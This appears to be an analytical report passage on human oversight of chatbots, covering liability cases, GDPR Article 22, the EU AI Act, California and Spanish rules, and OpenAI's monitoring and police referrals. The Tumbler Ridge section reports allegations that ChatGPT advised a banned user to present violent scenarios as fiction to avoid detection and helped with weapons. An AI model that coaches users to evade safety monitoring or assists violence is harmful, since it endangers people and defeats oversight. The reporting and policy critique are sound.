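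Human approval would probably not have protected Air Canada from this claim, because an employee who approved the wrong reply would also have been acting for the airline. But negligence depends on whether the company took reasonable care, and a deployer with records of testing, audits and quick corrections could at least argue that it had, an argument Air Canada did not make. The deployer might still lose, since Rivers thought it obvious that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website.

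In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued after ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot, falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled in OpenAI's favour in May 2025, partly because OpenAI had warned users about errors and the journalist had not believed the claim. An airline would find that defence harder to use, because customers reasonably expect its own bot to know its refund rules.

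In the same month, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* to proceed. A mother had sued over the suicide of her son, who had used the company's companion chatbot. The ruling did not decide whether the company was liable, but it suggests that a chatbot company may have to defend its safeguards as well as the chatbot's individual statements. An obvious question would be whether anyone could have interrupted a dangerous conversation.

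### What counts as human involvement?

Liability for misleading statements can reach almost any deployer. The laws that define human involvement reach far fewer chatbots, and they treat a person who approves without checking quite differently:

| Law | Chatbots it reaches | Does approval without checking count? | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | Those that decide, or largely determine, something with legal or similarly significant effects | Very probably not | Now |
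| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (EU) | Those with a high-risk purpose | Unclear: the articles mainly cover the system's design and the choice of overseer | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Rules on automated decision-making (California) | Those that replace human judgement in certain significant decisions | No | From January 1, 2027 |

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to such decisions if they are "based solely on automated processing". Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a note by a group of British barristers, describes the word "solely" as a long-standing concern. Read literally, the word would let an insurer avoid the article by having an employee click "approve".

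The Court of Justice of the European Union made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA, a German company, scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, which argued that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. But the German court that referred the case had found that a bank almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. The EU court held that if a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision. Otherwise companies could avoid Article 22 by calling the score a preparatory step.

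According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the judgment covers banks whose staff were involved but nearly always followed the score. That interpretation would also cover a vendor whose chatbot scores insurance claims for an insurer that almost always accepts its recommendations. However, the result rested on a factual finding about how lenders used the scores (Verfassungsblog, 2023), so a court would need similar evidence about the insurer.

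The judgment applies less clearly to an insurer that runs its own claims bot. The court was partly worried that the bank making the loan decision could not explain the score, while SCHUFA, which could, did not make the decision. That problem does not arise when one company does both. Even so, under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, token human involvement does not count, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. An insurer whose employees approve the bot's rejections without reading them should therefore assume that Article 22 applies.

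How often reviewers overrule a chatbot is useful evidence of whether they check its work, but it is easy to misread. Suppose 3% of a claims bot's recommendations are wrong and a careful reviewer catches 60% of those errors. She will agree with the bot 98.2% of the time, which could look like approval without checking. She has about a 16% chance of never overruling it in 100 decisions. In 1,000 decisions she should overrule it about 18 times, so a reviewer who never does is probably not checking much.

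Article 22 still allows a company to make automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Decisions based on health data need explicit consent or a law justified by substantial public interest. An insurer could therefore automate claims for water damage more easily than claims for injuries.

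Article 22 could clearly apply to a bot that rejects claims, but not to one that gives opening hours. It is harder to classify a bot that tells a customer she has no valid claim if she then never files one. The court interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include a calculation, so the bot's answer might count as one if it relied on her personal data. Handing the conversation to a person before the bot gives that answer would avoid the question of whether Article 22 applies.

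Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

A provider can meet its design duty even if the deployer's employee approves everything unread. The deployer is in a weaker position because it must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If the instructions require a review of each recommendation, approving without checking would breach them. If they don't, a trained employee with full authority who habitually presses "approve" might satisfy the wording of the law while defeating its purpose. Regulators could narrow this gap by treating an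 impossible workload as a failure to support the employee.

These duties apply to a benefits bot but not to most customer service bots. The National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026) that the EU had postponed the high-risk duties until December 2, 2027 for listed purposes and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. A benefits bot that runs in 2026 is still subject to Article 22.

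California has the most specific test of whether a review is real. Its rules cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. As Faegre Drinker (2025) explains, a business avoids this label only if the human reviewer

- knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
- reviews and analyses the output along with any other relevant information
- has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

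An employee who approves without checking fails the middle condition. One who reads only the chatbot's summary of a claim may also fail it if the full conversation contains something relevant. The Californian test therefore suits chatbots better than simply requiring a signature.

Failing the test does not make the decision illegal, but the business must then meet the duties listed in JD Supra's *California’s 2026 CCPA Regulations*. These include notice before use, an explanation on request, and a way to opt out unless an exception applies. The business can therefore choose between paying for proper reviews and giving people more control over automated decisions. The duties start on January 1, 2027, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025).

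The rules apply to decisions about lending and other financial services, housing, education, work and healthcare. Insurance is not on this list, so the rules may well not cover a bot that rejects household claims. The California Privacy Protection Agency also declined to mention AI by name in the definition, explaining in its *FSOR Appendix B* that the rules already cover AI used for significant decisions.

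Consumer Watchdog criticised late changes for narrowing the definition too far. An earlier version also covered technology that facilitates a human decision, but the right to opt out now seems to apply only where the technology fully replaces human judgement. That could exclude a bot that strongly influences a human reviewer but doesn't replace them. The three conditions reduce this risk only if someone checks whether companies meet them. A company's claim that its reviewers analyse every case is weak evidence if they have ten seconds for each one.

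### The right to reach a person

Spain has taken a simpler approach by giving customers a right to speak to a person. BOE's *Ley 10/2025* (2025), the official text of the country's customer service law, prohibits answering machines and similar systems as the only means of customer service. A company that uses a conversational bot must let the customer ask for a person at any point. The person must answer in real time, and a dissatisfied customer can ask for a supervisor.

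The law covers large companies and basic services such as energy, transport and telecommunications. It took effect in December 2025, but companies have until December 28, 2026, to adapt their services, according to KPMG (2026). Mora (2026), in *El Gobierno lo hace oficial*, reports fines of up to one million euros. Companies may still use bots to sort calls and handle simple requests, as Infobae's *Ya es oficial* (2026) explains, although some news coverage describes the law as a ban on bots.

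Companies must answer 95% of requests for a person "on average" in under three minutes. This could mean that the average wait must be under three minutes, or that at least 95% of customers must wait less than three minutes. In the earlier example, 72 customers an hour each wanted ten minutes with an employee, which is enough work to keep 12 people constantly busy. Under a standard queueing model, the first reading would require 14 employees and the second 17. The second reading is more natural, because the 95% would otherwise have little purpose.

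The industry association DigitalES objected that the target resembles the standard for emergency calls and would force thousands of companies to oversize their call centres, according to Telecinco's *Atender llamadas en menos de tres minutos y prohibir contestadores automáticos* (2026). The calculation partly supports the objection, because 17 employees would be idle almost 30% of the time, although they could answer emails between calls.

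Insurers, like other financial services, follow their own law, which the same act amended. Their duty is less demanding than some reports suggest. Mora, for example, lists them among the companies with the strictest obligations. Insurers that offer telephone or electronic service must provide personal attention and may not rely on bots alone, but they don't have to answer calls within three minutes. They must answer as quickly as their available staff and technology allow.

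The United States has no general federal right of this kind. In July 2025, two senators introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act, which would make companies disclose their use of AI in customer service and transfer customers to a person in the United States on request, but the bill has not become law.

A right to reach a person helps customers only if they know they need one. It would not have helped Moffatt, who spoke to an Air Canada employee by phone the same day the chatbot replied. The employee gave an approximate bereavement fare, and there is no evidence that they discussed whether Moffatt could apply after the flight. Moffatt had no reason to doubt the chatbot's answer, and so no reason to check it with the employee.

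The Spanish right to speak to a person also doesn't guarantee independent judgement. The employee must have suitable training, but the law doesn't prevent them from reading out a reply drafted by the same bot the customer wanted to avoid. A deployer that takes the right seriously should show employees the policy and the customer's messages before the bot's suggestion.

### Can a human reviewer make accountability worse?

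The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a person in the loop can absorb blame for a system they barely control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that the person protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447, after which the public focused more on the operators' mistakes than on the design of the systems they were using.

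An insurer could create the same problem without intending to. Suppose a reviewer checks 60 drafts an hour, 5% of them are seriously wrong, and she misses 40% of those. In an eight-hour shift, she approves about ten seriously wrong replies. When a customer complains about one, the insurer can find her name beside it and blame human error. But she didn't choose the model, write its instructions or set the pace, and another employee in her job would probably have approved about as many.

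As the Air Canada case suggests, the company will usually still pay the customer. The reviewer risks discipline, dismissal or, in professions such as medicine, a complaint against her licence. Elish's examples are historical accidents, so they don't show how often chatbot deployers blame their reviewers. Some reviewers are also careless. The argument is strongest where the deployer already knows that reviewers miss many errors but keeps their workload the same.

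Ben Green objects to the oversight rules themselves. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. Requiring oversight can then legitimise a flawed system, because officials and the public accept the system, trusting a safeguard that doesn't work.

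Suppose an insurer's employees wrongly reject 1% of claims. A bot would wrongly reject 5%, so the insurer would not let it decide alone. A reviewer who catches 60% of the bot's errors lowers that rate to 2%, and the insurer decides to use the bot. The reviewer has made the bot much safer, but customers now face twice as many wrong rejections as before. Whether oversight helped depends on what the insurer would have done without it. Here it would have kept its employees deciding claims, so comparing the bot with and without a reviewer misses the increase in wrong rejections.

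Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and go through public review. This seems right for a benefits bot that can leave people without heating, but it would be excessive for a shop's returns bot, whose mistakes are easy to correct. Requiring proof in advance could also delay a system that would make fewer mistakes than an overworked office, so the agency should compare the system's expected error rate with the office's current one rather than expect perfection.

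Both arguments are reasons to make someone responsible for the oversight as well as for each approval, but neither is a good reason to remove people from sensitive decisions. The insurer could name a manager who sets the reviewers' workload, approves changes to the bot and must explain the results. This would move some of the blame to a person who can fix the problem. A manager without the budget to hire reviewers would be another crumple zone, blamed for failures they couldn't prevent, so the role needs the power to slow the bot down or switch it off.

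Reviewers need similar authority on a smaller scale. An employee who must ask permission to overrule the bot, or whose bonus depends on speed, is free to disagree only in theory. A reasonable test is whether she can reject three drafts in a row, taking as long as she needs, without having to explain herself to anyone that day.

The manager should also have to prove that the reviews work, for instance by testing reviewers with planted errors. Suppose the reviewers miss 40% of them, twice the insurer's limit. The manager should answer for the errors that get through if all the reviewers do about equally badly, but if one misses far more than colleagues with the same workload, it is fairer to look at that reviewer.

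### What the deployer can prove

Air Canada didn't produce the contract terms it relied on in its defence. It also offered no figure for the bereavement fare, and Rivers inferred that it had no evidence against Moffatt's estimate. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chat. A customer without one might have struggled to prove what the chatbot had written, so deployers should let customers download the conversation.

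Detailed records also let outsiders find human mistakes. Rivers listed each fare, charge and tax, and his figures add up to damages of $670.88, not the $650.88 he awarded. Two addition errors seem to have cost Moffatt $20, and nobody could have found them from the total alone.

For a chatbot, the useful records are the full conversation, the version of the model and its instructions, the policy passages it retrieved, and any alerts. If a person reviewed the reply, the deployer should also keep the draft, the final text, the reviewer's name and how long the review took. Deployers of high-risk systems under the AI Act will have to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. That may be too short for an insurance claim, since a customer might not discover that an answer about her cover was wrong until a pipe bursts a year later.

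Under Spanish law, the company bears the burden of proving that it met its obligations. Companies outside the financial sector must also keep records of their service quality evaluations for at least five years and have their measurements audited. Extending that approach to human oversight would be sensible. A company that promises human review would then have to show how often reviewers caught mistakes, and customers would not have to prove that no review took place.

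| Design | Who can be named | Most useful records | Can the deployer show that someone could have intervened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | The reviewer of each reply or decision, and the manager who set the workload | Draft, final text, time spent, results of planted errors | Yes, but it also has to show that she had the time and information to notice the error |
| Human-over-the-loop | The supervisor on duty, and the manager who set the alerts and staffing | Conversation, alerts, number of open chats, response times | Only if an alert or her screen revealed the problem in time |
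| Human-out-of-the-loop, with audit after the fact | The manager responsible for the system | Conversation, audit results, dates of corrections | No, not during that conversation |

Human-in-the-loop oversight produces the clearest record, but that record can also count against the deployer. A log of three-second approvals is good evidence that nobody read the replies. Under human-over-the-loop oversight, blaming the supervisor is often unfair unless the records show what she could see. If she had 15 chats open and received no alert, the manager who set up her work that way should answer for the mistake.

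A deployer that only audits its chatbot's replies can't claim that someone could have stopped a particular one, but it can show how quickly it repaired the damage. After finding a wrong answer about refunds, it could search its logs for every customer who received the same answer, correct the mistake and offer compensation. Air Canada told Moffatt that it had noted the problem so it could update its chatbot. The decision doesn't mention any attempt to find other customers who received the same advice.

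## What if a chatbot's uses cannot be known in advance?

An insurer can grade its claims bot because it knows what customers will use the bot for. The provider of a general-purpose chatbot doesn't know this, because people can ask the chatbot almost anything. A woman may ask ChatGPT for a soup recipe and, an hour later, write in the same chat that she wants to die. The recipe needs no oversight, but the second message may need a person's attention within minutes. If the provider graded the whole product by the second message, employees would have to approve millions of recipes.

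Providers deal with this partly by leaving the businesses that build on their models to judge how sensitive a use is, and partly by judging the sensitivity of individual conversations as they happen. Lawmakers have set duties for whole types of product, such as companion chatbots.

### How well has Microsoft's 2020 judgement aged?

According to the account PDPC published in 2020, Microsoft considered conversational AI generally unlikely to deny people consequential services or create a significant risk of harm to society. At the time, such bots often answered frequently asked questions or ran inside consumer devices.

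The part about services still holds fairly well for general-purpose chatbots, which rarely decide whether someone gets a loan or a benefit. The part about harm holds less well now, although the evidence varies in strength. IMDA cites a reported case from 2025 in which a user replaced table salt with sodium bromide on a chatbot's advice and ended up in hospital. It also cites courts that penalised lawyers for filing case law that a chatbot had invented. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* links ChatGPT to numerous suicides and to a man who killed his mother and then himself, but this link doesn't show that the chatbot caused the deaths. In October 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026).

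Microsoft's remark could still be true of a typical conversation. But ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so even very rare harms add up to many cases. Nobody has published an actual rate of harm, and news reports aren't enough to calculate one, since they leave out harmless conversations and those in which a chatbot persuaded someone to get help.

### Leaving the grading to deployers

The most common solution is to write the limits into a contract, as Microsoft's 2020 account already described. Developers who used its bot technology had to agree not to use it for high-risk purposes without reasonable safeguards. They also could not use its Healthcare Bot as a medical device or a substitute for professional advice. IMDA likewise makes deployers responsible for assessing and reducing risks before launch, while model providers supply the information deployers need. This is sensible for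 an insurance bot, because the insurer knows that the bot rejects claims and the model's provider may not.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google set similar conditions in their usage policies, which customers accept when they use the models. The table compares Microsoft's terms, as it described them in 2020, with the policies that Google issued in December 2024, Anthropic in September 2025 and OpenAI in October 2025.

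| Company | High-risk uses | What a person must do | Whom the rule binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Law, healthcare, insurance, finance, jobs and housing, academic testing, journalism | A qualified professional reviews the advice or decision before it takes effect | Businesses that put the output in front of consumers |
| OpenAI | Tailored advice that requires a licence; high-stakes decisions in areas such as credit, insurance and housing | A licensed professional is appropriately involved in the advice; a person reviews the decisions | All users, including businesses |
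| Google | Decisions in areas such as employment, healthcare, insurance and social welfare | A person supervises automated decisions that could materially damage someone's rights | All users, including businesses |
| Microsoft | High-risk uses in general, with healthcare as the example | The developer provides reasonable safeguards | Developers who use its bot technology |

Anthropic's rule requires a human in the loop under any definition of the term. Google's requirement of supervision could allow human-over-the-loop oversight, and OpenAI's "appropriate involvement" is ambiguous. An insurer that moved its claims bot from one company's model to another's could therefore change its contractual duties without changing anything its customers see. For rejected claims, following the strictest wording would be safest.

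Little is publicly known about how often the companies enforce these rules. A provider can see the text that passes through its model, but it normally can't tell whether a doctor read the answer before a patient did. It could ask high-risk customers for proof, such as review logs or the results of tests with planted errors, though this would take both sides time and might push customers towards a less demanding provider.

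These contracts leave a larger gap because they work only when a deployer stands between the provider and the public. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also run their own chatbots, which discuss health, law and money with anyone who asks. In those cases, only the user is left to judge the use. IMDA notes that consumers rarely read terms of service, and a clause about prohibited uses is unlikely to influence someone in a crisis.

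A deployer can avoid part of the problem by limiting what its bot will discuss. An insurer using a general-purpose model can have the bot decline requests unrelated to insurance. Some customers will still tell the bot that they want to hurt themselves or someone else, so the insurer needs a fixed response and a named employee for those messages, even if the bot's ordinary work is graded as low in sensitivity.

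### Grading each conversation

Monitoring lets a provider see how someone is using the chatbot before deciding whether a person should review the conversation. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that a small team reviews the conversations of users who appear to be planning to harm others, and may refer imminent threats to the police. Al-Sibai reported in Futurism that the disclosure was buried in a long blog post and that people were furious about it.

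OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the process in more detail:

1. Software scans what users write and how they behave. It includes classifiers, which are programs that sort material into categories, as well as reasoning models and blocklists.
2. Trained staff read what the software flags, along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time. They can dismiss the case, decide that it breaks the rules, or pass it on for closer review. If it is serious enough for a ban, OpenAI closes the account, and the user can appeal.
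3. Cases with signs of serious real-world harm go to a deeper investigation, which assesses the overall risk against structured criteria.
4. If the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

This is closer to an audit after the fact than to human-over-the-loop oversight. An employee can ban the user, but nothing in the published process lets them join the conversation or correct a reply. The decision to call the police is human-in-the-loop, because software only flags the case and people decide whether to refer it. That is appropriate for a decision with such serious consequences, but it depends on the software flagging the right chats. Most alerts may be false, as in any search for rare events.

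ChatGPT directs suicidal users to helplines, and to protect their privacy, OpenAI did not report them to the police in 2025, according to The Mainstream's *OpenAI Confirms ChatGPT Messages Could Be Sent To Police* (2025). For teenagers with linked accounts, OpenAI may notify a parent if its software and trained reviewers detect signs of acute distress.

Outside tests suggest that these alerts are unreliable. For its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched its teen version. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new linked accounts, and no parent alert arrived. CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push* reports that the same research found alerts often came late or not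 at all. Testers' accounts may differ from real teenagers' accounts, so the true miss rate could be lower. But a parent who relies on an alert that doesn't come may be worse off than one who expected none and kept asking questions.

### The account flagged before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people, including five students, in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, and then killed herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that about 25 others were injured. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025.

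In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote that an automated system had detected that account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether it broke the rules and whether to tell the police (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI banned the user but did not refer the case to the police because it found no "credible and imminent planning". Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report, based on anonymous sources, that about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to call the police.

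In June 2025, the software raised an alert and people read the conversations. The standard they applied kept the case from reaching the police. More alerts or more reviewers would have made no difference under the same standard.

The ban also failed to keep the shooter off ChatGPT. She used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public, even though it had a system for finding banned users who return. What she did with that account is less certain. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) summarises a Mother Jones magazine article that does not describe its sources. According to the article, ChatGPT advised her to present violent scenarios as fiction to avoid detection, then discussed an attack with her. Joveski (2026), in *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed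 weapons*, reports a further allegation about help with weapon accessories. If these reports are accurate, the second account is the worse failure, because the chatbot was helping someone whom OpenAI had already banned for violent content.

Nobody has established that a referral in June would have prevented the shooting. Police had already visited the shooter's home several times over mental health concerns, according to Castanet. A report about violent chats might have changed their response, or they might have done nothing more. The British Columbia government, survivors and witnesses are suing OpenAI for negligence, and the courts may have to consider this question.

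### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April 2026 for not alerting the police. By then the company had changed its criteria. O'Leary explained that a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for reviewers to treat the risk as imminent. She wrote that OpenAI would refer the banned account under the new rules. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the alert thresholds.

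O'Leary wrote her letter 16 days after the shooting and dated the work with outside experts on the criteria to several months earlier, so OpenAI may already have had looser criteria, or at least been preparing them, before the shooting. She didn't mention any review of accounts the company had banned under the old criteria. A provider that lowers its threshold should review its recent borderline cases again, since the people in them may still be dangerous. There should be far fewer of these cases than new alerts, and staff have already read them once.

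In October 2026, OpenAI announced measures that act during a conversation. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically if someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). ChatGPT will also give all users less detail about past mass attacks, and give teenagers less practical information about weapons even when a question seems harmless.

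Ending a chat is a much milder step than calling the police, so software can reasonably do it on weaker evidence. If the software wrongly ends a novelist's chat, the novelist can complain or start again. But someone who is dangerous can also start again elsewhere, and ChatGPT can't calm them down once it has ended the chat.

Canadian politicians want binding rules as well. British Columbia's attorney general asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). A legal duty to report would take the decision away from a company concerned about its reputation. But if the law punished companies only for missing threats, they would have a strong reason to report anything doubtful.

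### Duties by type of product

Some laws avoid grading individual uses by setting duties for a whole type of chatbot. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, but exempts customer service bots. Operators must make clear that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled. They must also have a procedure for responding to users' suicidal thoughts that includes referring the user to a crisis service. If operators know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours that they are talking to AI and should take a break.

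None of these duties requires a person to read or supervise a conversation. The law guarantees a minimum automatic response, but it doesn't ensure that anyone notices when the response fails.

Illinois has gone much further for therapy. An August 2025 law bars companies from offering AI therapy to the public and requires a licensed professional to review and approve any treatment plan that AI helps to produce. Nevada passed similar limits that year. Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires disclosure and restricts what companies do with users' data.

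Under the Illinois approach, Dartmouth probably couldn't offer Therabot in the state as an independent service, even after its trial. But a person in Illinois can still describe her depression to a general-purpose chatbot, because its provider doesn't sell it as therapy. Oddly, the strictest rule falls on the product designed for therapy. Defenders can reply that people are more likely to trust something called a therapist, and that a ban at least stops companies from exploiting that trust. That's fair, but the ban protects only people who would have chosen a product with that label.

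Singapore's approach is lighter and covers more products. IMDA's voluntary transparency guidelines for generative AI chatbots name three types: general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, companions such as Replika, and bots for a particular field, such as an airline's assistant. IMDA adds that one chatbot may belong to several types and that the label matters less than the risk and context of its use. It therefore asks much the same of all of them, which is a short "info card" that tells users:

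- what the chatbot can and can't do
- how reliable and safe it is
- how the deployer uses and protects their data
- how to report a problem.

Each part should contain at least one concrete statement, so "we take safety seriously" would not be enough. IMDA suggests that general-purpose chatbots explain how they treat high-risk questions about health, law or finance, such as by sending users to a qualified professional. Deployers should also consider updating the card if many people start using the chatbot for a risky purpose it was not designed for, which a grade set before launch could miss.

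The guidelines set no level of human involvement, and deployers don't have to publish figures on how well their safeguards work. A suicidal user will not stop to read an info card, so the cards are more useful to parents, journalists and regulators, who can compare the promises on them with what the chatbot does. For example, a parent-alert feature would be easier to judge if the deployer had to state on the card how often the feature missed a serious conversation in testing.

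### Privacy, wrong referrals and missed ones

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or about two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and didn't disclose how many referrals led to arrests. It also didn't disclose how many conversations the referrals came from, which is the number that matters most for privacy. If staff read 500 flagged chats for every referral, they would have read 100,000 private conversations in three months.

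The best argument for reading users' chats is that the provider may be the only one who knows about a threat. A Florida case offers about as clear a reason for referral to the police as one could expect. A man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, according to Telegrafi's *Shkroi në ChatGPT planet për përdhunimin dhe vrasjen e ish-të dashurës*. OpenAI alerted the FBI, which passed two months of his chats to the local sheriff. There was also evidence outside the chats, as investigators suspected him of harassing her with calls and messages after the breakup. He pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking, written threats to kill and unlawful use of a phone, and was sentenced to eight years' probation.

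A case in Brazil is much less clear. Over about two months, a 36-year-old farmer wrote to ChatGPT about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities. The state police, who believed he planned to kill the boy by June 20, arrested him on June 19, 2026, three days after they received the information. A local police chief said everything the company reported proved true, according to InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026).

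The man denies intending any harm, and his lawyer says he was talking nonsense to a chatbot. Police found a noose and four bottles of unidentified substances, which they said could point to preparations for suicide. That is more direct evidence that he was in danger than that his son was. He spent 54 days in custody before a court released him with an electronic monitor, and prosecutors had not charged him when Daily Pakistan's *Man arrested for Planning Son’s Murder using ChatGPT* reported the case. The available evidence doesn't show whether the referral saved a child's life or put a distressed man in jail for things he would never have done.

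Investigators also received the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies. A court can't tell from his messages alone whether the chatbot discouraged him, just answered him or encouraged him. If a provider gives the police a user's words, it should normally give them the chatbot's words too. The provider has an interest in leaving them out, because they may show that its product made things worse.

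The best argument against frequent referrals is that they can harm people who never planned anything. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) reports that OpenAI defended its caution after Tumbler Ridge by saying that an unannounced police visit can be distressing and that over-enforcement raises privacy concerns. A visit can also be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis. And if people fear that an angry message will bring the police, they may stop confiding in the chatbot or move to one that nobody monitors. The provider would then lose both the warning their messages could give and its chance to calm them down.

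Comparing the harms case by case tends to favour the police visit. Suppose a killing is 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful visit, and a visit prevents one in ten killings. Referring someone to the police would then be worthwhile whenever the chance of a killing was above 1%, even though about 99 of every 100 people just above that threshold would never have killed anyone. Few people would want to live under that rule. The calculation leaves out the effect on everyone else who writes to the chatbot, and the unfairness of sending police to someone because of what similar people might do.

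Child sexual abuse material is easier to handle this way, because the material is illegal and no one has to predict what the user will do. OpenAI made 126,597 reports of it to the US clearing house in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. Whether violent talk is a real threat depends on the user's intent, which software and people both judge badly, so a provider can't safely report it on anything like that scale.

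Governments can also ask providers for users' conversations. OpenAI reports that requests for the content of users' accounts rose from 13 in the second half of 2024 to 146 in the first half of 2026. In the second half of 2025, it disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 content requests, but only one of ten emergency requests. Because people other than the provider's reviewers can obtain stored conversations, providers have a reason to delete flagged chats once staff have dismissed them and any appeal is over.

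A provider can respond to a worrying chat without calling the police. It can end the conversation, offer a crisis line, or contact someone the user has chosen in advance, a feature that OpenAI announced for adults in April 2026. These steps do much less harm when they are mistaken, so a provider can take them earlier. For cases just below the threshold for calling the police, it could have a second reviewer decide without seeing the first one's conclusion, and check the account again a few weeks later. A later check might have found the Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account, but only if OpenAI had become better at recognising returning users.
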